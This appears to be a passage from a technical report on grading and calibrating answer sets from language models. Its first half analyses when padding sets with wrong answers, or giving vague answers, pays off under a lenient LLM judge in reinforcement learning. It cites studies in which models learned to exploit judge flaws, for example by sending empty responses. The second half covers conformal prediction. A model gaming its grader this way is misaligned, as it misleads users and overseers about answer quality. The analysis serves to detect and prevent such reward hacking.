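Grading each answer separately and computing F1 from the results removes most of these problems, but the judge can still accept wrong answers. Suppose it accepts each wrong answer with probability f and always accepts right ones. A response has h hits and no wrong answers, and the key has N entries, so its F1 is 2h/(h + N). One more wrong answer raises the number of answers to h + 1 and the expected number of credited hits to h + f, so the expected F1 becomes

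2(h + f) / (h + N + 1)

This is an improvement when (h + f)(h + N) > h(h + N + 1), which simplifies to

f > h / (N + h)

The right-hand side is half of the response's current F1, so this is the half-F1 rule with the judge's error rate in place of the probability that the answer is correct. The rule also holds for a response that already contains wrong answers, if F1 is calculated from the credited hits.

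The formula assumes that the judge matches each wrongly accepted answer to an entry the response missed. A near miss of a condition the response already named should add nothing, because each entry counts once. If the judge instead matches each wrong answer to one of the N entries at random, only a share (N − h)/N of its errors add credit, and f must exceed hN/(N² − h²).

| Entries in the key | Hits | F1 before padding | Padding pays if f exceeds | The same, if some errors match entries already found |
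|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Never |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.47 | Never |

For a complete response (h = N), the first formula gives a threshold of 0.50. But such a response already has an F1 of 1, so padding can raise its score only if the grader counts more hits than the key has entries and allows scores above 1.

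The incentive to pad is therefore strongest for a model that finds few correct answers. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and the key has ten entries. A response with one hit and no wrong answers has an F1 of 0.18. Adding twenty wrong answers raises the expected score to 0.32, although the true F1 falls to 0.06. With eight hits, adding a single wrong answer lowers the expected score from 0.89 to 0.86. Jaccard protects slightly less against padding than F1 does, because its threshold is h/(N + h + 1), or 0.20 instead of 0.25 in the first row.

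A judge that accepts some wrong answers also rewards including more doubtful ones. If the judge accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being correct earns credit with probability p + (1 − p)f. When the response's credited F1 is 0.60, a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers lowers the probability at which an answer is worth including from 0.30 to 0.22.

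GRPO also changes when padding helps. If a group contains only padded and unpadded responses, and all responses of the same kind get the same score, only the order of the two scores matters. Adding a single wrong answer then helps only if the judge accepts it more than half the time, but adding several at once can help at lower acceptance rates. With ten entries, one hit and f = 0.15, adding five wrong answers raises the score whenever the judge accepts at least one, which happens 56% of the time.

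The weakest assumption is that f is the same for every wrong answer. A model can learn which near misses the judge accepts, and a model that knows more medicine can produce more convincing ones. A strong incentive to pad also does not guarantee that a model will learn to do it. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the sufficiency reward had no clear effect on a Phi-3.5-mini model with an initial exact score of 0.672, but after longer supervised training had raised that score to 0.764, the same reward lowered it by 0.087.

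### How often judges accept near misses

Mahmoud and colleagues measured judges' errors on rubric criteria, using a panel of three frontier models as the reference. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 4.4% of medical criteria and 4.1% of science criteria, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% and 19.8%. These are shares of all criteria, so the error rate among criteria that should fail, which corresponds to f, is higher. If a judge of answer sets had an f of 0.20, padding would raise the expected score of any response with a credited F1 below 0.40. With an f of 0.04, padding would raise the expected score only for responses with a credited F1 below 0.08.

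The error rate can also rise during training. The researchers measured how often the whole panel rejected criteria that a judge had newly credited between checkpoints. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. An f measured before training may be too low, because training makes responses that the judge wrongly credits more common.

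Of 53,447 such errors, 21% came from checking only whether the response was on the right topic, and 8% from accepting a related but different concept. Both kinds of error would give credit to near misses that pad an answer set. The largest group, 33%, came from giving credit when one part of a multi-part criterion was missing. A judge that grades each answer separately avoids that problem.

### Which flaws a model exploits first

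A flaw in the judge affects training only if the model sometimes writes responses that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with seven judges and 36 GRPO runs on mathematics problems. Some judges accepted meaningless responses, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The original model almost never wrote these, so the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to make it produce 14 kinds at chosen rates. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it.

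The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only six of the runs. The model exploited flaws only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for easy ones. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted response may be the only one in its group that earns a reward, which gives it a large advantage.

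Padding was not among the flaws tested. But a model that writes lists will usually vary their length, so it may produce some padded sets on its own. The result for hard problems also agrees with the calculation that padding helps most when a model has few hits. However, a model may find something easier than padding. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training collapsed in five of ten runs after the model discovered responses that the judge wrongly accepted, and 88% of those responses were empty.

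A model that learns to pad its answers would probably also pad them on new questions, because padding is tied to the form of a response. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that exploits of this kind carry over beyond the training questions, while exploits tied to one particular answer do not. In the study by Arunkumar and colleagues, the model that had learned to pad on artificial access rules also cited nearly every feature when it explained real rules.

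### Vague answers

"A chest infection" covers tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis. If a judge accepts it as a match for tuberculosis, the response gets a precision and recall of 1, and counting the answers won't reveal the problem. As the Gene Ontology example showed, a grader can reasonably credit a specific answer with the broader terms it implies. Here the judge does the reverse, crediting a broad term with a specific one.

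*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi et al., 2026) measured how often a model gives overly broad answers when it names the object in a picture. Its judge marks each answer as wrong or as correct at one of several levels of detail, so "dog" for a Samoyed counts as correct but generic. On pictures of car and aircraft models, almost 75% of Qwen2.5VL-7B's answers were generic. The best of 64 attempts was much more specific than a single attempt, so the model could often have given a more specific answer. Training with a lenient judge did not cause this habit, but such a judge would not reward the model for being more specific.

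Rewarding only the most specific answer would push a model to guess when it does not know. Angheben and colleagues therefore set the standard separately for each picture. "Warbler" earns the reward if it is the most specific correct answer in the GRPO group, but not if another response correctly says "golden-winged warbler". They report a better balance between detail and correctness than other methods achieved on kinds of picture that were not in the training data. However, a group in which every response is equally vague gives no training signal, and the method needs a judge that can recognise levels of detail.

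### Remedies and their costs

**Grading each answer separately.** A program can extract the list from a response and have the judge compare each answer with the key, as in DeepSearchQA. This stops the judge from accepting a whole list because of one right answer, but it needs more comparisons, and the program can make mistakes in extracting the list. Arunkumar and colleagues simulated such mistakes by randomly changing whether each feature counted as cited. With a 5% chance of error per feature, the trained model's exact score was 0.821, close to the 0.838 of the first run without errors. At 15%, it was 0.678, lower than before training. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature means that about 80% of responses contain at least one mistake. Requiring the model to write its answers in a fixed format should prevent most of these mistakes.

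**Computing precision by rule.** The judge decides only which answers match, and a program counts them and calculates F1. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any reward based on recall. As the previous section explained, that term also penalises correct answers missing from the key. F1 can also stay high despite padding when most of the possible answers are right. On the real access rules, the model that cited nearly everything had a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its F1 was 0.779, higher than the 0.740 and 0.745 of the models trained on the exact reward. Reporting precision separately would have shown the problem.

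**Limiting the number of answers.** *DRBench* (2025), a test of research agents, scores recall but accepts at most five more findings than the key contains. Without the limit, several agents reached nearly 100% recall by copying whole documents. If such a limit were used with a coverage reward in training, it would still teach a model to give as many answers as allowed. For a key with three entries, the model would give eight answers, with a precision of at most 0.38. Requiring a fixed number of answers has a similar drawback.

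**Penalty per answer.** If the reward is the number of credited hits minus a penalty c per answer, an answer sure to be wrong adds f − c on average, where f is the chance that the grader credits a wrong answer. Padding stops raising the reward once c is greater than f, however many correct answers the model has found. This is an advantage over F1, which protects least against padding when the model is weak. The penalty also discourages plausible answers that are unlikely to be right. With f = 0.10 and c = 0.30, the model drops every answer with a probability below 0.22. A penalty per character, like the tiny one in DeepICD-R1's code, is less reliable because short answers incur almost no penalty.

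**Deducting for wrong answers.** Suppose each accepted answer earns 1 and each rejected one loses d. A wrong answer then adds f − (1 − f)d on average, so adding wrong answers raises the reward only if f exceeds d/(1 + d). This threshold is 0.20 for a deduction of 0.25 and 0.50 for a deduction of 1. But with a deduction of 1 and a perfect judge, a model maximises its expected reward by giving only answers that are more likely right than wrong. For the patient with four possible diseases, the most likely of which has a probability of 0.40, it would do best to give no diagnosis. The deduction also applies to correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

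Before training, a developer can test a judge by writing responses with known contents, such as complete sets, incomplete sets, sets padded with near misses and vague answers, and checking whether the judge ranks them correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues tested each reward this way on 60 cases and measured how often it scored the worse of two responses higher. The error was 0.132 for recall alone, 0.208 for sufficiency, and 0.090 for a language-model judge on the training rules. That judge also tended to score responses slightly too low. The model trained with it reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward, although this was only one run.

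In the same study, rewards that scored responses too high did more damage than rewards that scored them too low, for the same amount of ranking error. The ratio was 2.3 in the original experiment and 3.2 in the repeat, though the second figure is very uncertain. A judge that is too strict is therefore safer than one that is too lenient.

An audit covers only the cases that someone thought to include. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests graders with generated responses, warns that a grader with no false positives in the test may still have some elsewhere. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) used a method that needs no prepared errors. Its developers had the judge grade each real response ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. This finds responses that the judge grades inconsistently, but not those that it wrongly accepts every time. An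 audit should also measure how often the model writes padded sets before training, as Lyu and colleagues did. They sampled about 5% as many responses for this as there were in one training run.

**Checking during training.** Because judges' errors can become more common as a model learns, a stronger judge can rescore some responses at intervals. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this with GPT-4o on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. For answer sets, the equivalent figure would be the share of credited answers that the stronger judge rejects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses audits to correct the training update itself. In its language-model experiment, the judge's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed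 this. These methods take additional computing, and they depend on the stronger judge not sharing the weaker one's errors.

A developer can fine-tune the judge on padded sets labelled with their correct scores. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that similar retraining can work well against simpler flaws. GPT-4o accepted responses made up only of punctuation up to 35% of the time, and a judge called General Verifier accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of one set of mathematics problems. The paper's retrained judges accepted almost none of these responses.

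Retraining can fix known flaws but leave others. Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair by making the program reject one kind of meaningless response in four runs, and in all four the model exploited a different kind. They also compared a judge with a fine-tuned version that was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. After retraining, a developer therefore needs to repeat the audit with kinds of padding that were not in the training data.

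## Conformal prediction: answer sets with guaranteed coverage

To use conformal prediction, a developer runs a finished model on questions with known answers, records how it scores the right answers, and sets a cut-off so that the answers passing it include the right one for a chosen share of new questions. The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, reserves one batch of questions for this step. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the method works with any model and any score, however poor. The basic form applies to questions with one right answer, and answer keys with several entries need a different definition of coverage.

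### Setting the cut-off

Suppose a hospital wants the answer set to include the patient's true disease 90% of the time. The error rate, α, is then 10%. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. These form the *calibration set*. In this example, n = 99.
2. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the question badly. A common choice is one minus the model's probability for the answer.
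3. Score the right answer to each calibration question.
4. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score is the cut-off.
5. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For the patient whose four possible diseases have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains the first three. For a patient with one disease at 0.95, it contains only that disease. For the first patient, expected F1 is highest with two answers and expected Jaccard with one.

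The model's probabilities do not have to be accurate. If an overconfident model often gives the right answer a probability of only 0.02, right answers in the calibration set will have high scores, the cut-off will rise to about 0.98, and the sets will grow to make up for the model's errors.

If the calibration set is too small, the answer set must include every possible answer. With eight questions and a 10% error rate, the threshold's position among the ranked scores is 8.1, which rounds up to nine, but there are only eight scores. A 10% error rate therefore needs at least nine calibration questions, and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

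### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. This is true if, for example, all 100 questions are random draws from the same stream of patients. If we score the right answer to each question and rank the 100 scores from lowest to highest, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90/100, its rank is 90 or lower, so the score is no higher than the cut-off and the right answer is in the set. The argument does not depend on what the score measures, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one.

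In general, as long as no two scores are tied,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Ties can push coverage above the upper bound but not below the lower one. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the lower bound to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. A hospital that draws one calibration set and keeps its cut-off may therefore get a coverage rate somewhat above or below 90%. With 99 calibration questions, the standard deviation of that rate is about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration questions sufficient for most purposes, and with that many, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

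### What the guarantee leaves open

**Coverage for a particular group.** Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. The same can happen with medical specialties. A developer can calculate a separate cut-off for each specialty, but each then needs its own calibration questions, and a specialty with only eight questions would get sets containing every answer.

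**Coverage for a particular question.** Suppose a method with 90% coverage includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15, and a patient has five possible diseases with probabilities of 0.55, 0.14, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10. The set contains only the first disease. If the probabilities are accurate, that diagnosis has a 55% chance of being right, but a doctor who knows the method's coverage might think it is 90% certain. In general, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every possible question.

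**Coverage after the mix of questions changes.** Suppose the sets contain the true disease for 98% of routine patients and 82% of complicated ones. If the calibration set has equal numbers of each, coverage is 90%. At a referral hospital where nine patients in ten are complicated, the same cut-off gives 84% coverage.

The loss of coverage can also be small. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, built sets of possible next tokens for a small language model. Their cut-off, calibrated on a question-answering dataset, gave 89.7% coverage there and 88.4% on Wikipedia passages, against a target of 90%. The average set grew from 4.3 tokens to 6.7.

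If the scores are random numbers, the method still reaches 90% coverage, but only by including about 90% of all possible answers. A score that better separates right answers from wrong ones gives smaller, more useful sets.

### Threshold scores and adaptive prediction sets

One minus the probability of an answer is called a threshold score, because the resulting set includes every answer above a fixed probability. This score gives the smallest sets on average, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, but it tends to cover hard groups of questions too rarely and easy ones too often.

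*Adaptive prediction sets* instead score each answer by adding its probability to those of all the more likely answers. For the patient with four possible diseases, the scores are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 1. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the program adds answers to the set, starting with the most likely, and stops when their total probability reaches the cut-off. The table compares the two methods using a cut-off of 0.85 for both, though in practice each method would have its own cut-off from the calibration set.

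| Model's probabilities | Answers with a threshold score | Answers with an adaptive set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.55, 0.14, 0.11, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten answers at 0.10 each | 0 | 9 |

A threshold score gives an empty set when the model is least sure, because no answer reaches 0.15. The adaptive set has nine answers, which makes the uncertainty obvious.

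Adaptive sets can become very large when there are many unlikely answers. Kotla and Kotla applied them to Gemma-2B, which chooses each token from a vocabulary of 256,000. The sets averaged 847 tokens at 91.2% coverage. When they removed tokens that almost never occur, the average fell to 142, and when they also sharpened the probabilities, it fell to 4.3. But sharpening alone gave only 76.4% coverage. A cut-off correctly recalibrated on 3,000 examples from the same dataset should give coverage much closer to 90%, so the procedure may have a fault that also affects the 4.3 figure.

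### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions suit conformal prediction because the possible answers are known, and a developer can read the model's probability for each option letter. Companies that sell access to a model may not reveal all of these probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses set size to study when medical models should decline to answer. For OpenAI's closed GPT models, it takes the scores from the few most probable tokens that the company's interface returns.

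If a model's probabilities aren't available, a developer can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, sampled 20 answers per question from six openly released models on two medical exam datasets, MedMCQA and MedQA, and two general ones, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Uncertainty estimates from answer counts distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as estimates from the model's probabilities. On MMLU, a randomly chosen right answer had lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one 67% of the time with counts and 66% with probabilities. On MedQA, both figures were 60%, not far above chance.

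Yang and Liu calibrated separately on eight subjects, including clinical knowledge and college medicine, using 100 random splits for each. The average error rate stayed within the target in every subject, and more accurate models produced smaller sets.

Scoring options by counts works poorly when the model is often wrong. An option that never appears in 20 samples has a frequency of 0 and so a score of 1. If this happens to the right option in 10 of 99 calibration questions, the cut-off for a 10% error rate is 1, and every set contains every option.

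Even with access to probabilities, the sets can be too large to help. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen, a general model, and Jais, a model designed for Arabic, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Both models have seven billion parameters. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. The table shows the results for a 90% target after the models' probabilities were adjusted to reduce overconfidence. The last column is calculated from the two before it, which is possible because a set that contains every option always contains the right one.

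| Model and language | Accuracy of a single answer | Average share of options in the set | Sets with every option | Overall coverage | Coverage when the set leaves something out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 25% | 90.5% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 40% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 55% | 90.2% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 67% | 90.0% | 70% |

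A random selection would need to include 90% of the options to get the same coverage, so Jais was barely better than chance on the Arabic questions. Two-thirds of its sets included every option. Those sets always contain the right answer, which kept overall coverage near 90% even though the remaining third missed it about 30% of the time. A reader who relied only on the smaller sets would therefore get about 70% coverage. Mariya warns against attributing the differences to language, because the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

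Temperature scaling, which adjusts the probabilities, removed 82% to 93% of the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. But Qwen's sets for the English questions averaged 2.51 of the four options, the same as before. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities for a question more or less extreme but keeps the options in the same order, so it cannot move the right answer up the list.

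### Asking again with fewer options

If a conformal set rules out some options, a developer can ask the model the question again with only the remaining ones. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, tested this on three small to medium-sized open models, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with a 95% coverage target. If the set is empty, has one option or has all of them, the program keeps the model's original answer. Otherwise it gives the remaining options new letters and asks again.

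The table shows results on MMLU with the models' own probabilities as scores. Each cell gives the average number of options in the set, with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Options in the question | Llama-3 | Phi-3 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.56 (−0.2) | 2.21 (−1.2) | 2.94 (+0.1) |
| 10 | 5.53 (+1.5) | 4.36 (+3.1) | 7.79 (+0.1) |
| 15 | 7.69 (+2.1) | 6.64 (+4.6) | 11.71 (−0.2) |

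The gains were largest where the set removed many options. Gemma-2's sets kept about 12 of 15 options, and asking again made almost no difference. The method helped none of the models much on questions with four options. Most medical exam questions have four or five options, so they are poor candidates for it. The biggest gain in the study, 6.4 points with these scores, came when Llama-3 had to choose the right software tool from 15.

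When the scores are the model's own probabilities, excluding the right option from the set can't lower accuracy, though Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest that it sometimes did. Any non-empty set includes the most probable option, which was the model's original answer, so if such a set excludes the right option, the model had already answered wrongly. The losses must come from questions where the model first answered correctly and then changed its answer when asked again. They may also be chance, since none of the falls was statistically significant.

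The researchers also trained a small neural network to produce scores that make the sets smaller. On MMLU with ten options, it reduced Gemma-2's average set from 7.79 to 6.08 options, and accuracy after asking again rose from 53.9% to 57.9%. With the trained scores, asking again raised accuracy in 24 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and number of options, and 13 of these gains were statistically significant. With the models' own probabilities, it raised accuracy in 19, and 9 of the gains were significant.

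### Free-text answers

When a question has no fixed options, a program has to collect candidate answers by sampling from the model, and even a set of all the samples may not contain the right answer. The program therefore can't always reach the coverage target, as it can with multiple-choice questions by including every option.

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the lowest error rate that a given number of samples allows. Suppose none of the model's 20 sampled answers is right for 20 of 99 calibration questions. The lowest achievable error rate is then about 20/100, or 20%. No cut-off can give 90% coverage, because a cut-off only removes answers.

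The usual calibration step also fails here, since a question with no right sample has no right answer to score. Instead, for each possible cut-off, Li and colleagues count the calibration questions whose set would contain no acceptable answer, add one for the new question and divide by n + 1. They use the strictest cut-off that keeps the result at or below the target error rate. In the example, the most lenient cut-off gives (20 + 1)/100, so the target must be at least 21%.

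They tested this on five models and six datasets, including medical exam questions with the options removed, science questions and questions about company finances. Coverage generally fell short of the target when the target error rate was below the calculated minimum, and met or exceeded the target when the rate was above that minimum. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but each additional sample helped less. Changing the score had little effect on coverage but noticeably changed set size, as the theory predicts.

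The guarantee also depends on the grader. In this study, an answer counts as right if a language model rates its similarity to the recorded answer above a threshold, 0.7 in the main experiments. If the model rated "chronic kidney failure" similar enough to "acute kidney failure", a set containing only the chronic condition would count as covering the acute one. Stricter thresholds raised the minimum error rate and made the sets larger. Sampled answers can repeat each other in different words, so the researchers merged near-identical ones, which made the sets smaller.

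Xu and Lu (2025), in *TECP*, sample ten answers to each question and keep only questions with at least one acceptable sample. This avoids the problem of missing answers, but their coverage rates apply only to the questions they keep. If the filter removed 30% of questions, 95% coverage on the rest would mean about 67% coverage overall.

Their score is the *entropy* of an answer, which is the model's uncertainty about each token as it wrote, summed over the whole answer. On two question-answering datasets and six models, coverage was between 94% and 100% at an allowed error rate of 10%. But the sets were large, averaging between 8.95 and 9.02 of the ten samples. The average fell to about five at an allowed error rate of 50%, and about one at 90%.

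Xu and Lu describe the sets as compact and take their similar sizes as a sign that the method works alike for all models. But a cut-off that keeps 90% of right answers should remove more than 10% of wrong ones if the score separates the two. Here it removed almost exactly 10% of all samples, which suggests that the score barely separated them, unless nearly every sample was right. Xu and Lu also allow a version that calculates the cut-off from all samples, which would automatically give sets of nine. Removing one of the ten samples at random would do about as well, because each remaining question has at least one right sample, so random removal would lose the only right answer at most 10% of the time.

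These studies provide little evidence about law. MMLU includes a few legal subjects, but neither Yang and Liu nor Vishwakarma and colleagues base their arguments on them. Free-text legal questions would raise the same sampling and grading problems as medical ones.

### Do people decide better with answer sets?

A doctor who receives a set of three diseases still has to choose a treatment. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized trial to test whether such sets help people make decisions, with 450 paid participants from the general public. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming the object in a photograph, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence, for instance as a person or a place.

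Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the conformal sets had about the same coverage as the lists of three. They told participants the coverage rate but not which answer the model ranked highest. The effect size in the table is the improvement in average accuracy with conformal sets compared with lists of three, measured in standard deviations between participants.

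| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Coverage, lists of three | Coverage, conformal sets | Average conformal set size | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

Participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those with lists of three on every task, and more accurate than those without help. All these differences were statistically significant. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

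People benefited mostly from short sets, especially when the set had a single answer, which never happens with a list of three. When Cresswell and colleagues deliberately enlarged the sets for the emotions task to an average of 2.77 answers, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% that people reached with lists of three. On the objects task, sets from a weaker model were also much less helpful, although the coverage guarantee still held. Set size is therefore a concern for medical models like those that Mariya tested, whose sets contained most of the options.

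People with conformal sets still did worse than the model alone on two tasks. On emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time and the model 67.2%, so they would have done better to accept the model's first choice, if they had known which one it was. On the objects task, people beat the model even without help, although they saw each photograph for only 0.22 seconds. But for several kinds of object that the model often got wrong, such as batteries and buckets, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help.

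The trial did not include doctors, lawyers or other experts, who might know when to reject the model's suggestions. It also did not compare conformal sets with a single answer and a stated confidence, or with a list of answers and their probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is unclear how sets affect decisions compared with these alternatives, and that the best way to use a set is not well defined. A decision usually depends on how likely each possibility is, and a set doesn't include those probabilities. From the set "tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis", a doctor learns which diseases to consider, but not whether tuberculosis is likely enough to justify isolating the patient.

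## Coverage guarantees when more than one answer is acceptable

Split conformal prediction sets its cut-off from the score of the right answer to each calibration question. A question with three acceptable answers has three such scores, and the developer has to decide which one counts. That depends on what "the set covers the answer" should mean:

- The set contains at least one acceptable answer. This is enough for an any-one question.
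- The set contains every acceptable answer, which is the strictest reading of a list-all question.
- The sets miss no more than a chosen share of the acceptable answers on average. This also suits list-all questions, if a few omissions are tolerable.

### The same calibration set under two promises

Suppose a model gives each candidate code for a discharge summary a probability of being correct. A hospital has nine summaries with known codes and wants 80% coverage.

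| Summary | Probabilities of the correct codes | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.70, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.65, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Any cut-off that lets in a correct code also lets in the most probable correct code, so a set contains at least one correct code exactly when it contains the most probable correct one. The hospital can therefore calibrate on the "Highest" column as if each summary had a single right answer. The cut-off is the eighth highest value in that column (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.55.

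By the same reasoning, a set contains every correct code exactly when it contains the least probable correct code. The eighth highest value in the "Lowest" column is 0.10.

A new summary has eight candidate codes, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The first guarantee gives a set of two codes, and the second gives a set of six. The proof from the previous section covers both guarantees because each question still contributes one score.

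The two rules can also be combined. The Japanese exam key {2, 4} or {3, 4} accepts either pair. If options 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.60, the first pair is complete at a cut-off of 0.50 and the second at 0.30. The question's score should be the higher of these two cut-offs, 0.50, because only one pair has to be complete.

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced calibrating on the best-scored acceptable answer in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*. They compared it with calibrating on one acceptable answer picked at random. The table shows results for a 90% target.

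| Task | Set size, random answer | Coverage | Set size, best-scored answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from Wikipedia | 1,245.7 | 98% | 198.0 | 90% |
| Finding evidence for a claim | 13.8 | 98% | 4.0 | 90% |
| Screening molecules for drug properties | 429.8 | 99% | 84.1 | 90% |

When calibration uses a random answer, most of the set is there only to meet a stricter guarantee than the task needs. Even so, 198 candidate answers are far too many for a reader. The question-answering result also excludes the hardest questions. Fisch and colleagues considered 5,000 candidates per question and kept only the 2,895 of 3,610 test questions that had a right answer among them. Counting the excluded questions as misses lowers the 90% coverage to about 72%.

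### Conformal risk control: a limit on the average share missed

For the third promise, each question has a *loss*, which is the share of its acceptable answers that the set misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to keep the average loss on new questions at or below a target α. Their method chooses the smallest sets for which

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration questions) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

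Here n is the number of calibration questions and B is the largest possible loss. The term B/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the new question has loss B. With 99 calibration questions, a target of 10% and a maximum loss of 1, the condition is 0.99 × (average loss) + 0.01 ≤ 0.10, so the average loss on the calibration questions must be at most 9/99, or about 9.1%.

In the hospital example, n is 9 and α is 20%, so the nine losses may add up to at most 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1. A cut-off of 0.20 misses one of the three codes on summary 6 and one of the two on summary 9, for a total loss of 0.83. Any higher cut-off also misses a code on summary 7, which raises the total to 1.33, so the cut-off is 0.20.

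| Promise | Cut-off | Codes in the new set |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct code, 80% of the time | 0.55 | 2 |
| At most 20% of the correct codes missed on average | 0.20 | 4 |
| Every correct code, 80% of the time | 0.10 | 6 |

For comparison, the half-F1 rule would include about three of these codes if the probabilities were accurate.

If the loss is 1 when a set misses the single right answer and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee has the same limitation, because it averages over both the calibration data and the new question.

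Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on photographs that can contain any of 80 kinds of object. With 4,000 calibration images and a target miss rate of 10%, the sets missed 9.96% of the objects on average over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points.

The average loss doesn't show how misses are spread across summaries. A hospital would meet a 10% target whether it missed one code in ten on every summary or every code on one summary in ten. A summary with no correct codes should have a loss of 0, since there is nothing to miss. If the program instead counts it as a complete miss, no cut-off can meet a 10% target once more than a tenth of summaries have no correct codes.

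### Why the method does not work for F1

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the answer set grows. The share of missed answers meets this condition, but F1 doesn't, because enlarging the set can lower the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

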